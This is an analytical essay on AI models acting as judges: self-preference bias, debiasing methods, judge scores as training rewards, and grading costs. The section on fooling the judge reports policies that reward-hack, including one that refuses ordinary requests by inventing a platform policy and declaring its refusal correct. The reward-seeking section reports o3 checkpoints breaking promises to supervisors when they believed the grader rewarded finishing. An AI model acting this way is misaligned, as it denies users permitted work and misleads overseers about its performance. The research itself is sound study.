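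Safety tests can have the same bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. It analysed 7,489 verdicts, allowing for how strict each judge was and how safely each model had answered. Judges were still somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. A company that relied on its current flagship to check the next one would tend to accept too many unacceptable responses.

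Researchers need a neutral baseline to show that a judge marks competitors down, because in a ranking any answer that moves up pushes others down. Chae and colleagues used the scores a judge gave to selections of story ingredients without a label. They then showed the judge the same selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The table gives the change in average score, on a seven-point scale, for five of the ten judges.

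| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

Changes of 0.10 or less in this table are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini and Kimi gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only marked other models down, and Claude and DeepSeek only marked themselves up. It made no difference who had actually made the selection. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

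This is the best available evidence that judges mark down other models' work, but the labels didn't name any companies. Real names seem to have a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. The judges seem to have been responding to reputation rather than favoring their own maker's models. There is no known published evidence that a company has trained its judge to mark down a competitor.

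Companies test one another's models, and the set-up can bias a comparison even if the judge is fair. DeepSeek, for example, let only its own V3 use majority voting on RewardBench. Using a competitor's model as the judge, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, avoids one conflict of interest but creates another if the judge's maker also has a model in the comparison. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each still had an interest in the outcome, but the other knew enough to challenge a doubtful finding.

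### Hidden names, mixed panels and corrected scores

Hiding which model wrote each answer is easy and removes the effect of labels, but it does little to reduce the effect of wording. On the 200 medical questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

Changing the grading instructions can reduce the bias somewhat. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to choose the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, though much of that average came from a 70% reduction in one judge, LongCat. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict was unreliable. It sometimes increased the bias slightly in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues saw an increase in Qwen models.

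A panel of judges from different companies reduces the effect of each judge's favouritism. If one of eight judges places its own answer two places too high, that answer's average rank moves by only a quarter of a place. But the panel has to be balanced. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the results, compared with a panel that gave every model family equal weight.

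Excluding each judge from votes on its own family's answers can introduce a new unfairness. Terra grades strictly, so leaving it out only when the panel scores Terra's answers would spare those answers a low mark that all other answers still receive. *CAREBench* avoids this by keeping all the verdicts and using a regression to estimate strictness separately from leniency toward a judge's own family.

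A panel also lets researchers look for favouritism directly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from three companies to decide whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers. If the judges were equally skilled and showed no favouritism, the judge from the reviewer's own company should be the lone dissenter in a third of split votes. It was the dissenter in about a quarter. That figure alone can't show whether there was favouritism, because favouritism would make this judge dissent more often when the other two decided the reviewer had missed the error, and less often when they decided the reviewer had found it, so the two kinds of split have to be counted separately.

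A panel of judges cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. The Decoder describes CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are, and reports experiments in which judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. If several companies have trained on text from the same source, their judges may agree for that reason alone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, developed a correction that needs no human labels. It starts from Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each judge compares models' answers in pairs, and after every comparison a model's rating changes by

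K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result depends on the two models' current ratings, and K determines how much one comparison counts. With the usual K of 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

UDA uses a small neural network to adjust both K and the result. The network receives numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when the winner resembles the judge's answer. It might then reduce K to 10 and count the win as 0.6, so the winner would gain only one point. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

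Zhang and colleagues trained the correction on the verdicts of ten models on 500 prompts and tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. Each correlation covers only ten models. ZhipuAI made three of them and employs several of the researchers, and its staff supplied the human labels.

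The simple average of the ten judges' original ratings had an even higher correlation, 0.89. UDA is therefore most useful to someone who can run only one judge, since the trained network can correct that judge's ratings without needing any from the others.

Greater agreement among the judges did not make them more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

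Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pulling every judge towards the average may make an exceptionally well-calibrated judge slightly less accurate. They also warn that if most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it. The correction would then do the most harm to a flagship that a company had trained to ignore length.

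## What happens when a judge's scores are used as training rewards

Customers who use a flagship to rank rival models want it to be fair, and the company that built it has another reason to care how well it judges, because its scores can also help train the company's next model. If a better judge reliably produced a better model, the company would recover what it spent on training the judge. Several 2026 experiments tested whether better judges produce better models by changing the judge or how it gives scores, then comparing the resulting models.

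### A judge in place of the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most direct test of a calibrated judge. They used rewards from a judge, a decision model with 26 billion parameters, to train Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight solutions to each math problem. The judge estimated the probability that each solution's final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key, and that probability was the solution's reward.

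To get each probability, the researchers averaged the judge's answers over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied a correction with two parameters. They had fitted these parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and kept them fixed during training.

They repeated the training with three other rewards. One came from the answer key, and another from a coin toss, which they included because Qwen models had improved at mathematics under random rewards in earlier research. The third, an ordinary readout, was the probability that the Qwen model underlying their judge gave to the letter of each option. After 100 updates, they tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

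| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gain in points | Calibration error of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | 0.65 | – |
| Ordinary readout | 75.5% | 3.35 | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 4.65 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 | – |

The policy learned about as well from the judge's scores as from the answer key. There was no sign of reward hacking. Solutions grew about a quarter longer, but they grew just as much under the answer key, and the judge's average score stayed below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The result covers only mathematics so far, but it would be very valuable to an AI company if it held for tasks that have no answer key.

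The experiment provides less evidence about whether calibration was responsible. The decision model had about half the calibration error of the ordinary readout, but the policy trained with it finished only 1.3 points ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one checkpoint twice, its two scores differed by almost a point. They call the comparison unresolved and their prediction of a better policy only partly supported.

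The ordinary readout also received the same kind of correction, so it was not an uncalibrated judge. The two judges also differed in how well they ranked solutions. When only one solution in eight was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary readout. A cleaner test would train one policy on a judge's calibrated probabilities and another on a distorted version of the same probabilities.

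The judge did worse on hard problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 updates on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. It reached 74.1% on MATH500 with the judge's reward and 75.3% with the answer key, a gap that could be chance. But the judge was overconfident on these problems, and its rewards for correct and wrong solutions differed less. They averaged 0.73 for correct solutions and 0.41 for wrong ones, while the answer key would have given 1 and 0.

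The answer key also has a weakness on such problems, because if all eight solutions are wrong, they all score 0 and GRPO gives the policy no training signal. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore tried having the judge find the first error in a failed solution and giving partial credit for the steps before it. Training with both this partial credit and the answer key brought the policy to 75.7%, which is not clearly better than training with the key alone.

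The researchers built the judge themselves and ran each training set-up only once. The judge was also 15 times the size of the model being trained. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a strong model teaching a weak one, which can't happen when a flagship model grades its own work.

### Why GRPO can ignore miscalibration

The math of standard GRPO gives a reason to expect calibration to matter less in training than it does to someone who reads the probabilities. GRPO never uses a score directly. It subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that answer.

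Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the first answer's advantage is 0.3 / 0.224, or 1.34. The table shows what happens when the judge's scores change.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantages | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
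| All scores halved | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Advantages | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Answer 3 overrated by 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Advantages | +0.65 | −0.09 | +1.03 | −1.59 |

Halving every score halves both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Adding a fixed amount to every score doesn't change them either. A judge that always gives half the true probability, such as 40% instead of 80%, would mislead a doctor, but it could train exactly the same policy as a perfectly calibrated judge.

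But if the judge overrates only answer 3, perhaps because it is padded or ends with self-praise, the update now reinforces that answer more than any other and slightly discourages the second-best answer. Biases towards length, style and a confident tone all have this kind of effect, because they affect some answers to a prompt and not others. A company that uses its judge only as a source of reward in GRPO is therefore likely to gain more from removing these biases than from correcting the judge's overall level of confidence.

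Overconfidence can harm training even when it doesn't change the order of the answers. If the judge exaggerates the four scores to 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01, the first two advantages become 1.02 and 0.98. Training then reinforces the best answer only slightly more than the second best.

The argument also depends on GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a variant that only subtracts the average, so halving the scores would have halved the advantages. If a judge were underconfident on one kind of problem, that kind would count for less in training. Subtracting the average would still have removed a constant error, however, and much of the difference in calibration between their two judges was in the overall level of their scores. The decision model underrated the policy's accuracy by 4 to 6 points throughout training, and the ordinary readout underrated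 it by 9 to 13.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between answers, which a calibrated judge estimates well. A judge that scores four answers 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 rates them as practically equal, but the division turns those scores into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update then gives a difference of a thousandth as much weight as the large differences in the table. A company that wanted its policy to benefit from calibrated rewards would do better to leave the division out, as it would when training the judge itself.

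### More accurate verdicts, but not always better policies

If GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, a judge that can't tell those answers apart is of little use, however accurate it is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured both judges' accuracy and their ability to tell answers apart. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The judge used a rubric for each question, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10.

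When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Across both judges, ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16. Most of the gains were small. The largest with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several others were within the variation between runs.

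Ties are the likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight answers, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied. GRPO can train the model to avoid the two weak answers, but it reinforces the other six equally, even if one is excellent and another barely adequate. If all eight tie, the group provides no training signal. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting.

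"Accurate" here means agreeing with the majority of three stronger models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the finished policies. GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same family, so its policies may have learned habits that happened to raise the final grader's scores. This could inflate the results for both formats, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

Sometimes the more accurate way of judging also produced the better policy. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate method in five of eight settings and produced the best policy in 12 of 16. Checking all the criteria in one call saved money but usually lowered the judge's accuracy and created more ties, and it produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

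The same judges were also useful when the policy wasn't trained. When a judge picked the best of several answers from an unchanged model, that answer beat a single attempt by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. Here too, the judge only has to rank the candidates, not measure how good each one is.

Scores can also bunch together without being tied. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion for copying text from an image, on which an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't solve this when the reward adds up several criteria, because it applies only to the total, and a criterion with bunched scores has little influence on the total.

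To solve this, Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion before adding them. If every answer passes, the scores are spread between 0.5 and 1, so 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.91 become 1, 0.875, 0.625 and 0.5. If every answer fails, the scores stay at or below 0.5, so stretching can't turn a failure into a pass. They also trained their judge by reinforcement learning and had a program check whatever it could. The complete method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests of image understanding. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the better judge.

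### Learning to fool the judge

Yu and colleagues warn that in training, any mistake a judge makes consistently becomes something for the policy to exploit.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a controlled setting. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The small judges' scores were used as rewards to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge graded the results.

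Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge's scores ended up reward hacking. Its score from the training judge climbed towards the maximum of 9 while its score from the reference judge fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

Policies trained by reasoning judges scored highly with both the training judge and the reference judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these policies, they found that it had learned to refuse requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note that the response had correctly refused, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy.

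The trick still fooled the reference judge after the judge's instructions were rewritten to describe it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2. On that benchmark, the policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had an 89.6% win rate in creative writing against a fixed opponent. That was above Gemini 2.5, at 85.2%, and just below OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%.

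A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs learned a different trick. It extended the user's request with requirements that its own answer already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the other answer down for missing them. This policy also came close to o3 on difficult prompts, scoring 86.2% against o3's 86.8%. Training with paired comparisons took about six times as long.

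Agreement with the reference judge was a poor guide to what would happen in training:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 0.88 | Training judge fooled, reference judge not |
| Non-reasoning with rubrics, 14 billion | 0.90 | Training judge fooled, reference judge not |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 0.86 | High scores from both |
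| Reasoning, 4 billion, without imitation | 0.85 | Training judge fooled, reference judge not |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to reward hacking, so a company can't choose a training judge by benchmark score alone. Having the small judge imitate the reference judge's reasoning changed the outcome, probably because the two then shared enough weaknesses for one trick to work on both.

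This second kind of failure is more dangerous for a company. Disagreement between the two judges alerts an engineer to stop the training, but when both give high scores, only someone who reads the answers will notice the problem. The models fooled here date from 2025, and newer flagships may resist these particular tricks, but training a policy against a newer judge may turn up new ones.

### Models that supply their own rewards

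In two further experiments, a model graded its own work, as Kimi K2 did. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which one task can take dozens of steps. For each task, a judge wrote a list of criteria and marked every attempt against it. With p criteria passed and f failed, the reward was

(p − f) / (p + f)

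The judge also identified the steps responsible for each verdict, so training could reinforce good steps more than bad ones within the same attempt. In most runs the judge was GPT-5.4. In one run the model being trained judged itself, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed in three separate calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed. None of the versions trained on the banking tasks.

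| Source of reward | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, harder | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Programs that check the result | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| The policy itself | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

The policy that judged itself did slightly better than the one rewarded by programs that check the result, although only the judged policies received credit for individual steps. A policy trained with random rewards reached only 74.0% on the standard tasks, so the judge's verdicts contributed real information. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of the policy itself raised the score on those tasks by about four points but made little difference on the other two sets. Training with GPT-5.4 cost $1,607 for 100 updates, compared with $316 when the policy judged itself. Each type of reward was tested in only one training run, so the smaller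 gaps could be due to chance.

The policy judged its own work leniently. In a simpler version with a single call, it gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of some 60,000 criteria, but a judge that passed everything would have matched 72%. It passed 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. GRPO can tolerate leniency that applies equally to every attempt, for the same reason it can tolerate inflated scores. Leniency towards only some attempts is still harmful, and the self-judged policy was less dependable on the harder tasks, completing 36.9% of them in all three tries, compared with 43.9% for the policy trained with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

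The other experiment is closer to the forecast because it trained the model to judge. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that splits a task into subtasks and hands them to copies of itself. The model writes a rubric for each subtask before handing it over, then scores the copy's work against that rubric. The score becomes the copy's reward.

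To train the rubric writing, the researchers ran several attempts at the same subtask and had a program or an outside judge determine which succeeded. For each pair of a success and a failure, the penalty was

max(0, margin − score of the success + score of the failure)

With a margin of 0.1, a success scored 0.7 and a failure scored 0.65 would incur a penalty of 0.05. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches the margin, so a rubric that scored the success 0.3 and the failure 0.1 would incur no penalty, and neither would one that scored them 0.9 and 0.1. The method trains ranking but not calibration, and comparing attempts at one subtask requires only ranking.

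| How the model was trained | Crafting tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail rewards from a program or outside judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rewards from its own rubrics, without rubric training | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rewards from its own rubrics, with rubric training | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Rubric training, but pass-or-fail rewards | 72.5% | 45.6% |

Training the model to write better rubrics raised its success rate by 2.6 points on one set of tasks and 9.2 on the other. On the crafting tasks, the model trained this way beat a version in which Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied the rubrics (73.1%). On the coordination tasks, the full method needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge as pass-or-fail rewards did. It reached 65.1% with an extra reward for dividing up the work well.

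This is the best evidence so far that training one network to both solve and judge can be worthwhile. Lyu and colleagues also argue that learning to judge makes a model better at solving tasks. The last row of the table is evidence against that as a general rule. When the model learned to write rubrics but its rewards didn't come from them, it did better on the crafting tasks and worse on the coordination ones. The benefit seems to come mainly from the quality of the reward.

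They also tried rewarding rubrics for spreading out the scores, which might reduce ties. Success on the crafting tasks fell to 65.8%, lower than with the pass-or-fail version. Spreading out the scores helps only if they put the answers in the right order, and a judge can do so while still ranking a failure above a success.

Both experiments had some outside checks. The small Qwen model learned from verified successes and failures, and both teams used programs to test their policies. Success is also hard to fake in AppWorld and the text games, because an agent either completes a task such as a booking or doesn't. A model that graded its own essays could much more easily give high scores to bad work.

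### Learning to please the grader

A trick such as the invented policy works on particular judges. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user or developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

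The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They used documents because a model may disbelieve such a claim in its prompt, or realise that it is being tested. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

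The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was honest when it believed honesty earned the reward, and rarely otherwise. The trend also appeared in harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints on average sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, training made little difference.

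Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. If that holds more widely, a judge that rewards a policy's tricks may also train the policy to favour whatever it thinks the grader prefers.

These figures don't describe the released o3, which also had safety training. The problem also isn't specific to language-model judges, since "grader" here covers any automatic scoring. A more accurate judge would make pleasing the grader conflict with doing the task less often. But training still couldn't penalise a model for caring about the grader when the two don't conflict, because both motives would earn the same reward.

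Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a policy can earn its reward with or without reasoning about what will be rewarded. In this model, such reasoning can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are diverse enough. Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking may increase as training continues because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments.

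That would create a difficulty for anyone training a flagship to judge. The obvious way to make its calibration carry over to unfamiliar tasks is to train it on hundreds of kinds of judgment, but this also makes training more varied. The flagship might then learn to predict which verdict its own grader will reward. That verdict is correct when the labels are right, but if they contain a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, a reward-seeking judge would get more reward by reproducing the error, even if it could tell that the shorter answer was better.

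## Why a company would or would not invest in judging ability

Training a flagship to judge takes labelled data, computing time and engineers' attention, and it may bring the risk of reward-seeking. A company will pay for that only if it expects a return. The argument that it will rests on four premises:

1. Many tasks that companies want their models to learn need a grader, because no program can check the answers.
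2. A strong grader saves human labelling.
3. Customers already use flagship models as judges.
4. Safety tests are more credible when readers know how often the grader is wrong.

Each premise gives a company a reason to want a good judge, but the premises don't show that the judge has to be the flagship model or that it has to be calibrated.

### Tasks that no program can check

Companies want agents that can handle customer support and open-ended research. Gandhi and colleagues point out that neither job comes with a program to check whether the agent succeeded, and that writing one is often as hard as the job itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot both gave this kind of reason for using a model as a judge in training, so the first premise is well supported.

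A company can make some of these tasks checkable by building a simulation, as AppWorld does for everyday errands. But AppWorld needed nine simulated apps with 457 functions, and nobody knows how to build a similar test of whether an essay is persuasive, so companies will probably still need graders.

The second premise is true if the alternative is to have people grade everything. At two minutes per answer, a person would need eight and a half hours to grade 256 answers, and a training run may need that many grades at every update. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Prompting for judge model customization*, calls human judges expensive and time-consuming. In practice, though, the older alternative is a scalar reward model, which needs people to label its training data only once. DeepSeek says its generative judge needs far fewer labels than a scalar reward model but gives no numbers. Any capable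 judge would also provide much of the saving. Training the judge and then checking it both require labels, which reduces the saving.

### What the grading costs

Suppose each training update uses 32 prompts with eight answers each. Scoring every answer once takes 256 calls to the judge. Each prompt's eight answers make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 896 calls, or 1,792 if the company runs each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. If the company could trust the judge not to be swayed by order, it could run each pair once and save 896 calls per update.

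The cost of these calls can be calculated from prices that Gandhi and colleagues give. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, while Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, cost $0.289 and $0.90. The table shows the cost of 1,000 updates, assuming that the instructions and question take up 500 tokens, each answer 1,500 and the judge's assessment 300.

| Way of grading | Calls per update | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-27B |
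|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 256 | $2,400 | $220 |
| Every pair, one order | 896 | $11,900 | $1,100 |
| Every pair, both orders | 1,792 | $23,700 | $2,300 |

Using GPT-5.4 as the judge would cost about $11,900 less if it needed only one order. Switching to Qwen would save about $21,400, even with both orders. A company that only wanted to save money would therefore do better to use a cheaper grader than to train an expensive one to ignore order, provided the cheaper one judges well enough.

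The cost rises quickly if the judge reasons at length. With 3,000 tokens of reasoning and assessment per call, judging each pair in both orders with GPT-5.4 would cost about $96,000. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from eight to 16 also raises the cost, because the number of pairs grows from 28 to 120. These sums are still modest for a company that trains flagship models, and it pays its own computing costs rather than list prices.

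The company could also get most of the saving without retraining the judge. One statistical correction for position bias worked when only 5% of pairs were judged in both orders. Here, that would take about 941 calls instead of 1,792. The correction removes a judge's average bias towards one position, but it doesn't fix verdicts that flip at random.

### What customers use judges for

Netflix has a model write one-line reasons for recommending a film, such as its similarity to one the member has watched. During a test that included about a month in Netflix's mobile app, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these lines a week, too many for people to read. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese report on Netflix's engineering post, describes how a second model passed or failed each line and gave a reason, which the first model could use to revise a failed line.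 Netflix discards doubtful lines by default.

People regrade about 300 lines a week. If they agreed with the judge on 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the check would reveal a large drift in the judge but could miss a small one. When the judge drifts, another model rewrites its rubric, and a person approves the change before it takes effect.

A calibrated judge would let Netflix choose how much doubt to accept before its system discards a line, but the judge it uses returns only pass or fail with a written reason. Netflix has not named the model behind the judge, so the example shows demand for judging at scale but not for a flagship model's judging.

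MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses AI judges to flag failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct at first, so an analyst would have had to read about 170 flags to find one real failure. The company changed some of its judge models, softened the rubrics, and flagged a message only if it failed every one of several repeated runs. After that, 49% of flags were correct.

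Repetition works because false alarms rarely happen several times in a row. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good messages and its errors are independent, about one good message in 8,000 will fail all three runs. One model's errors are usually not independent, so the real gain is smaller. The new set-up still caught every egregious failure in a synthetic test set, but requiring every run to fail a message may let subtler failures through.

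MagicSchool fixed the problem using existing models, though it would presumably have welcomed a judge that needed none of this work. Customers who can fix such problems themselves put less pressure on AI companies to improve their models.

### Google sells judging and tells customers to check it

Google sells a grading service that uses a general model such as Gemini as the judge. Google Cloud advertises batch grading, custom rubrics and a way to evaluate the judge. Google describes the model as "configured" for judging, and customers adapt it mainly by rewriting its prompt. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a Google course from Chrome for Developers, describes most foundation models as generalists and says developers can write a better prompt, fine-tune a model, or use one that someone else has fine-tuned for evaluation. None of this suggests that Google expects its flagship to be ready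 to judge without adaptation.

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing such judges. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports, it has three parts:

1. **Stability.** Give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. **Agreement with people.** Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
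3. **Several judges.** Have separate judges score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and run at least two different models on the same output.

Correcting for chance matters because test sets often contain mostly good items. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

Other companies' experience supports the first part. Scale AI's *Smoothing out LLM variance* reports that identical evaluations gave different results with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and it recommends using a group of judges. The evidence for using several judges is mixed. DataRobot's *Judging judges* tested large open models and found that a majority vote of three or five judges was no more accurate than a single judge, and that no arrangement agreed with human labels more than about 96% of the time. *When LLM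 judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Correlation matters because, by a standard formula, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduce noise only about as well as 1.2 independent judges would.

Google's guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, covers biases towards length, order and related models but not a calibration check. "LLM judges are not objective arbiters of truth," Google concludes. The warning is sound, but it leaves customers responsible for finding the errors in a product that Google sells. A company that charges by the token earns more when customers have to ask the judge twice, although a competitor could win those customers with a more reliable judge.

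### Safety tests and the grader's error rate

Suppose a judge flags 5% of model A's answers as unsafe. On a sample labelled by people, it catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. The actual rate of unsafe answers is then

(flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) = 2.3%

More than half of the flags were false alarms, so a company that published the raw 5% would make its model look much worse than it is.

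Now suppose the judge flags 4% of model B's answers, with the same catch rate but a false-alarm rate of only 1%. The actual rate is (4% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 3.4%, which makes B the less safe model. If the company had reused the false-alarm rate it measured on A, it would have calculated 1.1% for B and wrongly concluded that B was safer. The company therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

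This supports the premise about credibility, but the credibility comes from measuring the judge, which a company can do without training it. Training would still make the estimate less sensitive to errors in the measured false-alarm rate. If that rate on A were 4% instead of 3%, the estimate would fall from 2.3% to 1.2%. A judge with few false alarms would leave less room for such errors. A judge calibrated on the answers in question would be even more useful, because the average of its stated probabilities would equal the actual rate.

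An AI company might gain more credibility from a competitor's well-trained judge than from its own flagship, because readers have reason to suspect the flagship of favouring its maker's models.

### Cheaper graders and later corrections

The best objection to all four premises is that a smaller model may judge well enough. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. With the best method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the labels 71.0% of the time, at about $0.001 per judgment. The best result from a frontier model was 69.5%, by Claude Sonnet 4, at about $0.015. The 1.5-point gap is too small to show that Gemini was the better judge, but Gemini cost about one-fifteenth as much. These models are now old, and the price difference between large and small models matters more here than the scores.

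A company can also grade with a smaller version of its flagship. *DeepSeek-V4* comes as V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion. Flash would take roughly a quarter of the computation. Typed decision models can take even less computation.

The small grader's advantage shrinks on hard material such as logic puzzles, where GPT-6 Astra clearly beat the decision model JEV. A small grader also needs retraining as the answers it grades improve, whereas a flagship that learns to judge during its own training could keep up. A sensible company would send routine grading to a small model and difficult cases to the flagship. The flagship would still need to judge accurately on those difficult cases, where errors are hardest to notice.

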